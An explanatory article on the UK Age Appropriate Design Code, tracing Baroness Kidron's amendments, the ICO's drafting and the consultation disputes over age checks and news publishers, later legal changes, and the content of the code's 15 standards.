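# 5Rights Foundation and the UK Age Appropriate Design Code (Children's Code)

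## 5Rights, Beeban Kidron and the law behind the code

The Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, is a British statutory code of practice on how online services should handle the personal data of users under 18. Its 15 standards cover matters such as default privacy settings, location tracking and profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the code, as section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required. The code came into force on 2 September 2020, and services had until 2 September 2021 to conform. Section 123 began as an amendment from Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party, and the Government at first opposed it.

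Kidron directed the BBC's *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* and the second Bridget Jones film, and entered the Lords in June 2012 as a crossbencher, a peer who sits outside the parties. Her campaigning grew out of *InRealLife*, her 2013 documentary about teenagers and the internet. The campaign began with iRights, a coalition whose members included the children's charity NSPCC and the software maker Mozilla. The coalition's framework drew on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It said young people should be able to do five things: delete what they had put online before they turned 18, know and control what others do with their information, get support from adults, engage and disengage freely, and learn how to use and make digital things. Several of these ideas, including deletion and the freedom to log off, reappeared in Kidron's amendments.

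5Rights Foundation, the charity named after the five rights, was founded shortly after the amendment. The Charity Commission's *Trustees 5RIGHTS FOUNDATION* page dates Kidron's appointment as chair to 22 March 2018, after the Lords had finished considering her clause. She held the post until June 2025, when 5Rights Foundation (2025) announced that Sir Peter Wanless, a former chief executive of the NSPCC, would succeed her and that she would become Honorary President.

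### The gap behind the age of consent

The Data Protection Bill, which came before the Lords in autumn 2017, was meant to fit British law around the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR would apply from 25 May 2018, and Britain kept it after Brexit as the UK GDPR. It states that children "merit specific protection" because they may be less aware of the risks, but it does not specify what companies should build differently. Most of its language on children is in the recitals, a preamble with no binding force.

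Under Article 8, the binding article on children, a child can consent alone from the age of 16 when an online service relies on consent to process personal data. A member state may lower that age to 13, and ministers chose to do so. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford questions plan to set legal age of consent* (2017) excerpts a debate in which Lord Kennedy of Southwark pointed out that 13 was the lowest age the EU permitted.

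Kidron criticised this choice on 10 October 2017 at Second Reading, the first general debate on a bill. In Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL] Debate* (2017), which reproduces the official record, she calls 13 "an age of convenience" that ministers had copied from COPPA, an American children's privacy law dating from 2000. She argued that a single age limit did very little for children on either side of it. A 13-year-old became an adult for data purposes, and the limit barely worked for younger children. She cited figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, that 21% of 10-year-olds and half of 12-year-olds in the UK had a social media profile in 2016. Enforcing the limit properly might also mean collecting more data from children than from adults, to check their ages. She wanted minimum design standards wherever the user was likely to be a child, or might be one, and did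 not ask for a higher age limit.

### From consent to design

Her first draft still relied on consent. At Committee stage, on 6 November 2017, she proposed that a child aged 13 to 16 could lawfully consent only if the service asking met "minimum standards of age-appropriate design", which the Information Commissioner would set. The same condition would apply where a parent consented for a child under 13. She argued that consent means nothing "if you do not change the service on the other side of that consent", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate. She had the support of the NSPCC, the Children's Commissioner, the campaigner John Carr and Sonia Livingstone, an academic who studies children's lives online.

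Lord Ashton of Hyde, the minister in charge, gave a long list of reasons to refuse. He argued that services might shut out under-16s to avoid the cost of redesign, and that these children would move to obscure foreign sites with fewer protections. Teenagers would lie about their age, and he said men had won acquittals for sex with underage girls after meeting them on adult-only sites. Others would use anonymising tools and become harder for the police to protect. The proposal would also catch educational services and shops, and the regulator could hardly consult on standards and publish them by May. Kidron replied to the first point that a third of the nearly 3 billion people online were under 18, and she found it hard to believe that companies would abandon them over a request to take less data.

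The last and most important objection came from the regulator, which pointed out that consent is only one of the legal grounds on which a company may process personal data. A company can also rely, for example, on its contract with the user, and then Article 8 and everything attached to it no longer apply. The amendment as drafted would therefore have missed many of the services children use, and presumably a company could have avoided it by changing the legal ground it relied on. Kidron withdrew the amendment and went to negotiate.

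Five weeks later, when the Bill returned for Report stage on 11 December 2017, the Government had changed its mind. The new amendments were in the names of Ashton, Kidron, Labour's Lord Stevenson of Balmacara and the Conservative Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a former chief executive of the broadband company TalkTalk. In the debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2017), Stevenson attributed the reversal to the strength of feeling and expertise in Committee. Kidron thanked Sky and TalkTalk for making clear that there was no technical obstacle. Their testimony was useful, though neither company ran the kind of social network that peers mostly had in mind. Lord Puttnam, who said he had spent 20 years promoting the technology industry, could not understand why it was not part of the effort, and blamed head offices on the American west coast.

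The redraft dealt with the regulator's objection by moving the duty to write standards out of the consent clause and into the part of the Bill on the regulator's codes of practice. The duty now covered services "likely to be accessed by children", whatever the child's age and whether or not anyone had asked for consent. Kidron said she could not have achieved this without the Government's help. Ashton had raised the objection in November as a reason for refusing the amendment, but resolving it made the amendment much wider. The new wording also partly answered Baroness Howe of Idlicote, who wanted to know whether the code would apply only to products aimed at children, such as the chat app Facebook had just launched for six- to 12-year-olds, or to the main Facebook service too. Because the test is likely use, a service does not have to be aimed at children to be covered.

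Ashton promised that the Government would give the Commissioner a list of minimum standards to take into account. It closely followed what Kidron had proposed in Committee:

- default privacy settings
- data minimisation, meaning that a service collects no more than it needs
- the language and presentation of terms, conditions and privacy notices
- uses of geolocation
- automated and semi-automated profiling
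- how clearly a service marks marketing, product placement and other paid-for material
- passing data on to others or selling it
- strategies to keep users engaged for longer
- systems for reporting problems and resolving them
- a child's ability to understand and use the rights to erase, correct and restrict data
- access to independent, specialist advice on data rights
- any other aspect of design that the Commissioner considered relevant

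None of these items is in the Act. They were a ministerial undertaking, and Parliament left the content of the standards to the regulator.

Kidron and Stevenson failed to get the Bill to use an option in Article 80(2) of the GDPR that lets charities bring complaints without a mandate from the people affected. They wanted this because a small child can hardly be expected to know that a company has misused her data. Ashton thought it was enough that people could authorise a non-profit to act for them.

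### Who counts as a child

On the morning of the Report debate, the Government's announcement, *Children to be given extra protection online*, described privacy standards "for children under the age of 16". The digital minister, Matt Hancock, used the same age in his statement. But Kidron told the Lords that day that the standards would extend to all children. Howe noticed that the amendment contained no definition and asked for one.

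She returned to the point at Third Reading on 17 January 2018 with an amendment defining children as people under 18. She explains in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2018) that the Bill used 13 as the age of consent online and 12 in a clause on Scotland, so a company might later argue that the design code stopped applying at one of those ages. The clause on the code mentioned the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, but obliged the Commissioner only to "have regard to" it.

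Ashton opposed the amendment but conceded its substance. Article 1 of the Convention defines a child as anyone under 18, unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority. He argued that a Commissioner required to have regard to the Convention would have to consider everyone up to that age. In the ministerial extracts that Parallel Parliament publishes, he refers to services for children, "meaning everyone under 18". He also thought an explicit definition might do harm by presenting 10-year-olds and 17-year-olds as one group and by affecting other clauses that mention children.

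The Act therefore includes the duty to have regard to the Convention, but section 123 does not define "children". The under-18 reading rests on the reference to the Convention and on what the minister told the House. Howe's worry about the drafting was fair, but the regulator adopted the under-18 reading when it wrote the code.

### What section 123 orders

Under section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the Commissioner must prepare a code with guidance on "standards of age-appropriate design" for certain online services. Age-appropriate design means design that suits children and meets their development needs. The Commissioner has wide discretion to decide which standards are desirable, with "the best interests of children" in mind.

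The section covers "information society services" that process personal data under the GDPR and that children are likely to access. This is the legal term for most online services, including apps, games, websites, social media and connected toys. Preventive and counselling services are exempt.

Before drafting, the Commissioner had to consult the Secretary of State and others she considered appropriate, including children, parents, child development experts, children's advocates and trade associations. She also had to take into account that children have different needs at different ages. Any transitional period in the first code could last no more than 12 months. According to the annotated text of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the section took effect on 23 July 2018, and the only later change to its wording replaced "GDPR" with "UK GDPR" at the end of 2020.

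### Whether the code has teeth

Harding said in the Report debate that the code would change company behaviour only if it had teeth, and asked Ashton what powers it would give the Commissioner. Howe and others also pressed him on enforcement. Ashton replied that all of the regulator's guidance had teeth and that "statutory codes have sharper teeth".

The code has legal effect indirectly, through section 127 of the Act, headed *Effect of codes issued under section 125(4)* (2018), which applies to every statutory code the regulator issues under the Act. Failing to follow a code does not in itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings. But the code is admissible as evidence, and a court or tribunal must take a provision into account if it appears relevant and was in force at the time in question. The Commissioner must do the same when she carries out her functions under data protection law.

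If a game shows every player's location by default, no one can sue its maker simply for breaking the code. But the regulator can investigate whether the maker has broken the GDPR, for instance its rule that processing must be fair, and must consider what the code says about location when deciding. The maker can argue that it protects children in some other way, because the GDPR sets broad principles and leaves companies some choice of method, but it has to show that it complies. If it cannot, any penalty comes under the GDPR.

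Ashton gave the maximum penalty as £18 million or 4% of global turnover, and said it would be "foolhardy" for a company to ignore the code. Kidron gave the fixed sum as €20 million, and the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* gives it as £17 million. For the largest platforms, the maximum is 4% of turnover, which is more than any of these fixed sums.

Ashton also told peers that a breach would "weigh heavily" against a company, a prediction about how the regulator and the courts would behave. The Act requires them to take the code into account but does not specify how much weight to give it, so the code's force depended on how willing the regulator was to bring cases.

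### The worry about Europe

Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom feared that special British rules for children might move the country away from the GDPR and make an arrangement with the EU harder to reach. Britain was leaving the EU and would need it to decide that British data protection was "adequate", meaning close enough to the EU's own for personal data to keep flowing freely.

Kidron answered him directly. She said the amendment "in no way threatened adequacy", and that she and officials had gone through the question at length and taken advice from the barrister Jonathan Swift QC. She was less reassuring about enforcement against companies abroad, which she called a challenge for the Bill as a whole. The code's structure supports her on adequacy, because it interprets duties that were already in the GDPR, and a country that adds detailed guidance about children is not obviously protecting data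 less well.

### A duty in the law itself

In the code's first years, section 127 required only courts and the regulator to take the code into account, and companies' duties came only from the underlying GDPR. Parliament partly closed this gap in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The clause, in force since 5 February 2026, came from the Government and Kidron together, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code*.

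The Act changes Article 25 of the UK GDPR, on data protection by design and by default. It already required a controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, to adopt appropriate technical and organisational measures. A controller whose online service children are likely to access must now also take account of "the children's higher protection matters" when deciding which measures are appropriate. These matters are how the service can best protect and support children, the specific protection children merit because they may be less aware of risks and of their rights, and their different needs at different ages and stages of development.

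The amendment takes its test of likely access from section 123, and its words about specific protection echo the recitals that Kidron had dismissed in 2017 as non-binding. A company that designs a service without considering children now risks breaching the UK GDPR itself, and a case against it need not rely on the code. But the duty is only to take matters into account, which is weaker than a duty to achieve a result, and the new paragraphs mention neither the UN Convention nor "best interests". The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, notes that the change does not directly make the code binding legislation. It also treats the amendment as a divergence from the EU's GDPR, though one that adds protection, while divergence usually endangers adequacy by reducing protection.

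5Rights welcomed the new duty but was uneasy about the rest of the Act. In *New UK data law*, the charity warns that other provisions could weaken the code, because the code depends on the general law it interprets. The Act widens the definition of scientific research, makes it easier to reuse data for new purposes, relaxes the rules on automated decisions and lets organisations process data for certain "recognised legitimate interests" without weighing them against the individual's interests. The ICO undertook to review the code in light of these changes.

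Section 72 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* has since given the Secretary of State a power to change the age of consent by regulations. The new age can be anywhere from 13 to 16, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act adopted*. Because the redraft of December 2017 separated the code from consent, a higher age would not change which children the code covers.

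On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, as the Government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). One person, the Commissioner, held all of the ICO's powers, whereas the Commission has a board that shares responsibility for decisions. The Commission has the same role and powers as the ICO and is now responsible for the code.

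## How the regulator drafted the code and brought it into force

Kidron's clause was added to the Bill late, so the ICO had little warning that it would have to write the code. The Act gave the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, 18 months to submit a finished text, by 23 November 2019. Her staff had no foreign model to copy and started from first principles, according to the ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023), a review by ICO economists who had not worked on the code. It was also the ICO's first statutory code under the Act. Denham and her senior managers oversaw the drafting themselves, without a project board. People who spoke to the reviewers thought the ICO had lacked technologists who knew how online services operate.

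### Evidence from industry, children and parents

From June to December 2018 the ICO called for evidence from child development experts, groups representing children and parents, online services and trade associations, and received 97 responses. Many respondents expected age checks and parental consent to be a significant challenge, according to the *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The ICO therefore knew about this problem, which dominated 2019, before it published a draft.

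Over the same period, the research company Revealing Reality, working for the ICO, asked children, parents and carers what they thought about the topics on the Government's list. *Towards a better digital future* (2019) covers 11 of them, including location tracking, profiling and the resale of data. Fear of missing out often outweighed worries about privacy, and rewording a question could completely change people's view of an issue. The researchers interviewed children in groups at school, where the children often repeated what teachers and parents had told them. They did not observe what the children did online. DMG Media, the publisher of the Daily Mail and Metro, later quoted these caveats to argue that the evidence for the code was "alarmingly slim". The interviews are poor evidence of harm, but the ICO did not have to prove the need for a code because Parliament had already decided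 that there would be one.

5Rights also had some influence on the text. The draft's annex on children's development lists the charity's report *Digital Childhood* among its sources, alongside ICO-funded research by Sonia Livingstone. ICO staff dealt regularly with Kidron, 5Rights and the NSPCC throughout, and told the reviewers that staying impartial had required "a careful balancing act".

### The draft of April 2019

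The ICO published a draft with 16 standards on 15 April 2019 and took comments until 31 May. It expected the code to take effect before the end of the year (ICO, 2019). Kidron welcomed "the beginning of a new deal between children and the tech sector".

The ICO's draft code, *Age appropriate design* (2019), would have required services to set privacy to "high" by default. Location tracking and profiling would be off unless a service could demonstrate a compelling reason to turn them on. Another standard covered nudge techniques, design features that steer users towards the choice the designer prefers, such as a large green "yes" beside a small "no". The ICO included "likes" and "streaks" (rewards for coming back day after day) because they keep children on a service, which can then collect more data about them. Under the detailed guidance, services should not use such rewards to keep children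 engaged so as to maximise data collection. The draft did not ban the like button outright, but its headline standard was broader than the guidance and ruled out any nudge that encouraged children to "extend their use".

The most controversial standard required services that children were likely to use to apply the code to every user unless they had "robust" age verification. Asking people to state their age did not count as robust. A service for adults needed documented evidence that children were unlikely to use it. The draft named news websites among the services it covered.

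DCMS counted 446 responses to the consultation, while the ICO reports more than 450. Denham's staff also held over 40 meetings. Most respondents supported the aim of protecting children's data, according to the ICO's summary of the consultation, the *Age Appropriate Design Code of Practice* (2020). Respondents disagreed about scope, cost and method.

### Who objected

News publishers objected strongly. DMG Media's *Age appropriate design* calls the draft "an existential threat to every news website in Britain, apart from the BBC". DMG's MailOnline and Metro.co.uk earned all their revenue from advertising, most of it sold using cookies that reveal readers' interests. When readers refused cookies, the same advertisements brought in about 15% as much. DMG published nothing aimed at children, but 5.3% of its users were under 18, and it assumed this was enough to bring it within the code. DMG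 thought the BBC would escape because it carries no advertising, but this was doubtful, since the draft also covered non-profit services of a kind usually provided commercially.

News UK's *Age Appropriate Design code* (2019) argues on free expression grounds that the cost of age checks would take money from journalism and that children have their own right to seek information. Telegraph Media Group's *Response to the ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code Consultation* complains of a threat to the lawful use of data for advertising. The Telegraph also endorsed the submission of the advertising trade body IAB UK. The News Media Association, which represents publishers, wanted a total exemption, according to Press Gazette's *Exclude media from draft child data safeguards or 'undermine' news industry*.

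Technology companies worried more about whether the code was proportionate. The trade body techUK objected that a start-up would have the same responsibilities as a multinational and would have to cater for five different age groups (Bradley, 2019, *techUK response to the ICO's draft Age Appropriate Design Code*). The start-up lobby group Coadec complained that nobody had assessed the cost. The games trade bodies UKIE and TIGA also responded. Some respondents thought that likes helped children to express themselves and gain confidence, and asked for evidence of actual harm before the ICO restricted the feature.

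Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, agreed with much of the draft. Its *Comments on the ICO draft Age Appropriate Design Code of Practice* (2019) supports stronger default privacy and clearer information for children. But the group objected to compulsory age checks, and more than 280 of its supporters wrote to the ICO about them.

### Check everyone, or treat everyone as a child

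Website operators usually do not know how old their visitors are. Under the draft, they could therefore either give every visitor the version meant for children or check everyone's age. The ICO recommended combining the two by starting everyone on the children's version and letting adults prove their age to leave it.

DMG argued that none of these options would work for a free news site. If the site treated everyone as a child, it would lose the profiling that paid for its journalism. DMG expected the ICO's mixed approach to have the same result, because readers would not upload a passport to see advertisements. If the site checked ages before giving access, readers would go to one that did not.

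Age checks also reduce privacy. A site that previously knew little about its readers would have to collect proof of age from all of them, including the children the code was meant to protect, and Bradley argued that this contradicted the draft's own standard on data minimisation. Adults might have to identify themselves before reading lawful material. The draft acknowledged that some children have no identity documents, and these children could lose access to services suitable for them. DMG added that Facebook and Google would find age checks easiest to impose, so the code might strengthen the companies that worried its supporters most.

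Denham first tried to reassure publishers, calling their fears "unfounded" in July 2019, as Walker (2019) reported in *News industry fears over draft child data protections 'unfounded', says Information Commissioner*. Denham (2019) then wrote in *Protecting children online* that "We do not want to see an age-gated internet". She wanted services to set privacy high by default. In effect, she chose the first option and denied that it was so bad. On data minimisation, the ICO replied that a service may collect only the information it needs to establish age and may not use it for anything else.

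The ICO was blunter about advertising. It thought the responses showed "a general lack of awareness" of existing law, which already required people's consent for advertising that follows their browsing. A publisher would keep much of its income if readers could still turn profiling on by accepting cookies, and DMG itself had reported that the vast majority accepted them. This is a good answer for adults and older teenagers but a weaker one for younger children, because a child under 13 cannot give valid consent alone. The ICO conceded that the GDPR itself requires services that rely on consent to verify age, so the problem remained for those services.

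5Rights defended the code on broader grounds. It would "redress the balance" between children's needs and companies' commercial interests, in words quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020). That is a reason for companies to bear some cost, but it does not tell a website how to recognise a child. Kidron's remedy in 2017 had been to make services suitable wherever a child might be present, which reduces the need to check. 5Rights took up the practical question in a 2021 report on age assurance, *But How Do They Know It Is a Child?*

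### What changed in the final text

Denham submitted the final code to the Government on 22 November 2019, one day before the deadline, and the ICO published it in January 2020.

| | Draft, April 2019 | Final text, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | 16 | 15, with no separate standard on governance and accountability |
| Users of unknown age | Apply the code to everyone or use "robust" age verification | Apply the code to everyone or establish age with a certainty that suits the risk |
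| Stating one's own age | Not a robust check | Can be enough where the risk is low |
| "Likely" to be accessed | No definition | More probable than not |
| Likes and streaks | The nudge standard covers features that extend use | The nudge standard covers personal data only; guidance on prolonging use moves to the standard on detrimental use of data |
| News sites | Covered | Still covered, but as a low risk and with separate guidance |
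| Transition | Three months suggested | 12 months |

The objection to age checks had the most effect. According to the ICO's evaluation, staff had not anticipated how strongly people would feel about the issue, and the office changed its stance. Under the new wording, low-risk sites do not have to demand documents, but high-risk services must still either check ages or protect everyone. Each service judges its own risk. In Open Rights Group's *Data Regulator pushes ahead with age gates*, the group's director, Jim Killock, welcomed the change, but the group still feared that the threat of fines would bring in age verification "through the backdoor".

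Publishers got much of what they wanted, but not an exemption, because the ICO believed section 123 gave it no power to grant one. The ICO agreed guidance with the News Media Association. It promised that the code would not affect news content, that news sites would not need formal age verification and that they could still show targeted advertising if readers consented. The association's *NMA Welcomes ICO Assurances On News Media And Age Appropriate Design Code* (2020) records its approval. The Society of Editors still wanted a complete exemption and told Press Gazette that even a tick box asking readers their age could put them off, especially children.

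The ICO also changed the text in response to complaints about proportionality. It promised to judge services against the headline standards, treat the rest of the code as explanation, and consider a company's size and resources. UKIE welcomed this but wanted more clarity about how the code would apply to games, as Sinclair reported in *UK lays out standards for handling children's data*. The ICO rejected requests to limit the code to services aimed at children. It also rejected the complaint that the code would put British companies at a disadvantage, saying that data protection law already set the code's territorial reach.

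### Through Parliament

The code was then delayed for almost five months. Britain's withdrawal agreement still required it to notify the European Commission of new technical rules, and the Government did so on 22 January 2020. It could not lay the code before Parliament until the comment period ended on 23 April. Neither the Commission nor any member state commented.

The Government laid the code before Parliament on 10 June 2020, according to the evaluation, though the ICO's own timeline gives 11 June. Parliament had 40 sitting days to reject it and did not. The ICO issued the code on 12 August, and it came into force 21 days later, on 2 September 2020. The ICO soon began calling it the Children's code. The name made it better known, but some people told the reviewers that it suggested a code for young children and obscured that it also covers teenagers.

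### What the ICO expected it to cost

In January 2020 the ICO reported that DCMS saw no need for an economic impact assessment, because the code explained existing law. Open Rights Group objected, and the Secretary of State, Oliver Dowden, later asked for one. The ICO completed its impact assessment, *Age Appropriate Design Code* (2020), on 3 July, when the code was already before Parliament.

The ICO estimated that the code would cover about 290,000 businesses, a figure it took from the Government's work on a separate online harms law. It put the one-off cost of becoming familiar with the code at £60 million, or roughly £200 per business. It concluded that the benefits to 14.2 million children and up to 15.6 million parents and other responsible adults outweighed the costs.

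The £60 million covers only the cost of reading and understanding the code. The ICO also listed the costs of redesigning a service, such as changing default settings, rebuilding parental controls and removing nudges, but did not estimate most of them. It left out the two costs that worried companies most, because it attributed lost advertising revenue to the GDPR and the rules on cookies, and the expense of making different versions for different ages to section 123. This approach is defensible as an account of what the code itself added to the law, but it did not show companies what compliance would cost. The evaluation later acknowledged that the ICO had lacked the time for proper research and had relied on best estimates.

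### The transition year

Most respondents thought three months was far too short, and some expected the changes to take years. The Children's Commissioner was less sympathetic and advised platforms to start work before the code came into force. The ICO settled on the maximum of 12 months.

The year was meant to give businesses time to redesign their services, with help from the regulator. The ICO had surveyed businesses in February and March 2020 about the support they wanted, and it planned design workshops, advice for small companies and a separate programme for local news. It also set up a formal project board, which it had not had during the drafting stage.

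Companies still had to obey the GDPR during the transition. On 2 September 2021 the Commissioner began to take the code into account when deciding whether a service had complied with the UK GDPR and the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which govern cookies and electronic marketing. The ICO had said it would also consider what a company had done during the transition year to meet the standards.

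## What the 15 standards require

The code is more than 100 pages long, but the ICO assesses a service against 15 short headline standards. A service has to meet every standard that is relevant to it. The ICO calls the standards flexible and says they neither ban nor prescribe. That is true of most of them, but a few are close to plain rules, and four of those allow exceptions only for a "compelling reason".

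### Which services have to follow it

The legal definition of an online service covers any service "normally provided for remuneration", at a distance, electronically and at the user's request. The user does not have to pay, so a free game or search engine funded by advertising counts. A charity's app also counts if it is the kind companies usually sell.

The code doesn't cover websites that only give information about a real-world business, even if customers can book appointments on them. It also excludes scheduled television and radio, ordinary phone calls, police work and public services with no commercial equivalent. The Act exempts counselling services, but a general fitness or wellbeing app has to follow the code. Schools are exempt too, according to the ICO's *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code*, though the company that supplies a school's software may not be.

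It is harder to decide whether children are more likely than not to use a service. Under the code, this depends on how much the service appeals to children and what it does to keep them out. The code also refers to a "significant number" of children, which the ICO's *‘Likely to be accessed’ by children* later explained as more than an insignificant number. Children need not be a large share of the users. Evidence can include complaints from parents, advertising aimed at children and research on similar services.

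The ICO refused to set a numerical threshold, but its invented case studies indicate the scale. A dating site with two million monthly users, more than 50,000 of them aged 15 to 17, has a significant number of children, while a site for the over-50s with 200,000 users and fewer than 20 children a month does not. Children make up about 2.5% of the dating site's users, roughly half the share DMG Media had reported for its news sites, so the publisher was probably right to assume that the code covered them. When the ICO consulted on the guidance, 63% of respondents agreed that it helped with certainty, but some complained that "significant number" was still unclear, as the ICO acknowledged.

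The code advised services unsuitable for children, such as dating and pornography sites, to focus on keeping children out, in which case it would not apply. A provider could take this to mean that an adults-only label was enough. In September 2022 the ICO clarified that adult-only services are in scope if children are likely to use them (ICO, 2023). Such a service can either apply the code to all its users or use effective age checks. Only the second option makes much sense for a pornography site, so in practice the code gives these sites a reason to keep children out.

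The code also applies to companies abroad that offer services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour. Its original text exempted companies based elsewhere in the European Economic Area, which would have excluded a platform run from Dublin. That exemption ended with the Brexit transition period, before the regulator began to apply the code.

### Four duties behind the rest

Under the first standard, the best interests of the child should be "a primary consideration" in the design of a service. The phrase comes from Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Denham's foreword to the code calls these interests "the primary consideration", but the standard's weaker wording lets a company weigh other things as well. The ICO accepts that companies may pursue profit, but says commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

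A company can argue that advertising keeps its service free, and that a free service supports children's rights to play and to find information, which the code also lists. The code defines best interests as whatever is best for the individual child, which a platform with millions of users can hardly know. The code gives no formula for weighing competing interests, but it requires the company to write down its reasoning.

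Companies record that reasoning in a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks a use of data creates and how the company will reduce them. The second standard requires every service in scope to complete one before launch, in line with Article 35 of the UK GDPR. The assessment must cover the commercial interests the company has considered and risks such as grooming, compulsive use and lost sleep. The ICO expects larger companies to consult children and parents in most cases. A company that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the regulator before going ahead. Publishing the assessment is good practice but not compulsory, so outsiders often cannot see how a company has balanced these interests.

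The third standard, age appropriate application, requires services either to establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk or to apply the standards to all users. This choice came out of the 2019 dispute over age checks. A service that is not certain enough of its users' ages can also make its data processing less risky. The code lists several methods of age assurance, including self-declaration, estimates from a user's behaviour, third-party age checks and confirmation by an adult account holder. It discourages services from accepting only passports or similar documents unless the risk warrants it.

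The regulator has become stricter since then. In January 2024, the ICO (2024) updated the Commissioner's formal 2021 Opinion on age assurance. One part of it, *Risk assessment and age assurance*, lists large-scale profiling, tracking and targeted marketing among the activities likely to be high risk. Unless it treats everyone as a child, a service that does these things needs the highest possible certainty about users' ages, and self-declaration alone is not enough.

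Ofcom and ICO's *Age Assurance* (2026) deals with services that set a minimum age, commonly 13. These services will generally have no lawful basis for processing younger children's data, so they should have an effective age gate. The regulators suggest facial age estimation, digital ID or one-time photo matching. They reject self-declaration and behavioural profiling for this purpose, although the code had listed profiling as a possible method. Stephenson Harwood's *Joint ICO/Ofcom statement on age assurance* notes that the ICO had already fined Reddit and MediaLab over missing age checks.

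These services now have a much narrower choice under the third standard. Applying the code to everyone still protects a 15-year-old whose age the service does not know, but it does not make it lawful for a service to have a 10-year-old user if its terms exclude her. Although the code's text has not changed since 2020, its requirements for these services are now closer to compulsory age checking.

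The sixth standard, on policies and community standards, requires a company to uphold its own published rules, or in the ICO's words "say what you do and do what you say". If a company advertises live moderation or says it does not tolerate bullying, it needs systems that deliver this. Otherwise its collection of children's data may be unfair under Article 5(1)(a) of the UK GDPR. One weakness of the standard is that it requires less of companies that make vaguer promises.

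Age matters throughout the code, which divides childhood into five age bands as a guide. A service may use slightly different bands if it can justify them.

| Age | The code's name for the stage | What the code assumes | What should happen when the child tries to weaken a privacy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Pre-literate and early literacy | Follows simple rules; text is of little use | An audio or video prompt to leave the setting alone or fetch an adult |
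| 6–9 | Core primary school years | Has a basic idea of privacy but misses most uses of data | A cartoon, video or audio explanation, with the same advice |
| 10–12 | Transition years | Often has a first phone; responds strongly to peers and rewards | A written, cartoon, video or audio explanation, with the same advice |
| 13–15 | Early teens | Wants independence and may overestimate their ability to cope | An explanation, and a prompt to ask an adult if worried or unsure |
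| 16–17 | Approaching adulthood | Has fairly robust online skills but can still be impulsive | An explanation, and a prompt to check with an adult or another trusted source if worried or unsure |

### Limits on data and default settings

The standards that constrain companies most are about what they may do with data and how they set up an account.

| Standard | Rule | Exception in the standard | Main basis the code gives in the UK GDPR |
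|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Detrimental use of data | No use of data shown to harm children's wellbeing, or contrary to industry codes, other regulation or government advice | None | Article 5(1)(a), fairness |
| 7. Default settings | High privacy from the start | Compelling reason | Article 25(2), data protection by default |
| 8. Data minimisation | Only the minimum data for features the child is knowingly using, with a separate choice for each | None | Article 5(1)(c), data minimisation |
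| 9. Data sharing | No disclosure of children's data | Compelling reason | Article 5(1)(a) and (b), fairness and purpose limitation |
| 10. Geolocation | Off from the start, with an obvious sign during tracking; visibility to others ends with each session | Compelling reason | Recital 38, specific protection for children |
| 12. Profiling | Off from the start, and allowed only with protection against harmful effects | Compelling reason for the default; none for the protection | Article 5(1)(a), fairness, and Article 22, automated decisions |
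| 13. Nudge techniques | No design that leads children to give unnecessary data or weaken their privacy | None | Article 5(1)(a), fairness |

The code does not define a compelling reason, but the company must demonstrate that it has one and take account of the child's best interests. Sharing data to protect a child from abuse qualifies, but selling it for commercial reuse is unlikely to. Commercial features that rely on profiling should normally be off by default. Profiling could be on by default to give a disabled child subtitles, and a news publisher that controls its content and follows the Editors' Code might justify a personalised news feed. The ICO suggests a company might be able to argue for using location data to compile unintrusive statistics on regional demand.

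A second exception to the defaults is probably more valuable to companies. A company does not have to offer a privacy setting for data that it needs to provide its "core" service, because without the data the child would have nothing to use. A map app needs the user's location, for example, but suggesting places to visit is an extra, so it needs a setting. Advertising based on a child's behaviour is almost never core, even if it funds the rest of the service. The ICO warns that it will "look very carefully" at claims that something is core.

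"High privacy" means that other users cannot see a child's data, the company uses only essential data, and third parties receive none until the child changes a setting. The data-sharing rule also covers transfers within a corporate group, so a platform cannot freely pass a child's data to a sister company.

The fifth standard is the code's main tool against features designed to keep children online. Its headline covers uses of data "shown to be detrimental", which suggests that harm must be proved. But the detailed guidance takes a precautionary approach where official bodies have formally recommended one, as the UK's Chief Medical Officers have for addictive features. The guidance therefore advises against using personal data to offer rewards for longer play or to start the next video automatically. A company could object that the ICO assesses it against the headline and that nobody has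 proved harm. The ICO would probably answer that the headline also mentions government advice.

### What the child sees

The fourth standard, on transparency, requires concise, prominent privacy information in language suited to the child's age. It also requires "bite-sized" explanations when a new use of data begins, since few children will look for a privacy policy. The standard builds on Articles 12 to 14 of the UK GDPR.

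The eleventh standard requires a service that offers parental controls to explain them to the child and to show an obvious sign whenever a parent is monitoring the child's activity or location. The standard applies even to children under five, but it does not require services to offer parental controls. The ICO reasons that children also have a right to privacy from their parents, and that constant monitoring may affect their sense of identity.

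Nudges include prominent "yes" buttons, flattering wording for one option, and privacy settings that take six clicks when the alternative takes one. The thirteenth standard prohibits these only when they push children towards less privacy. It allows nudges towards more privacy or taking a break, and the ICO recommends them for younger children.

The fifteenth standard requires prominent tools for children to report concerns and exercise their data rights, such as buttons to download or delete all their data. Small children should have an icon they will recognise as "I need help".

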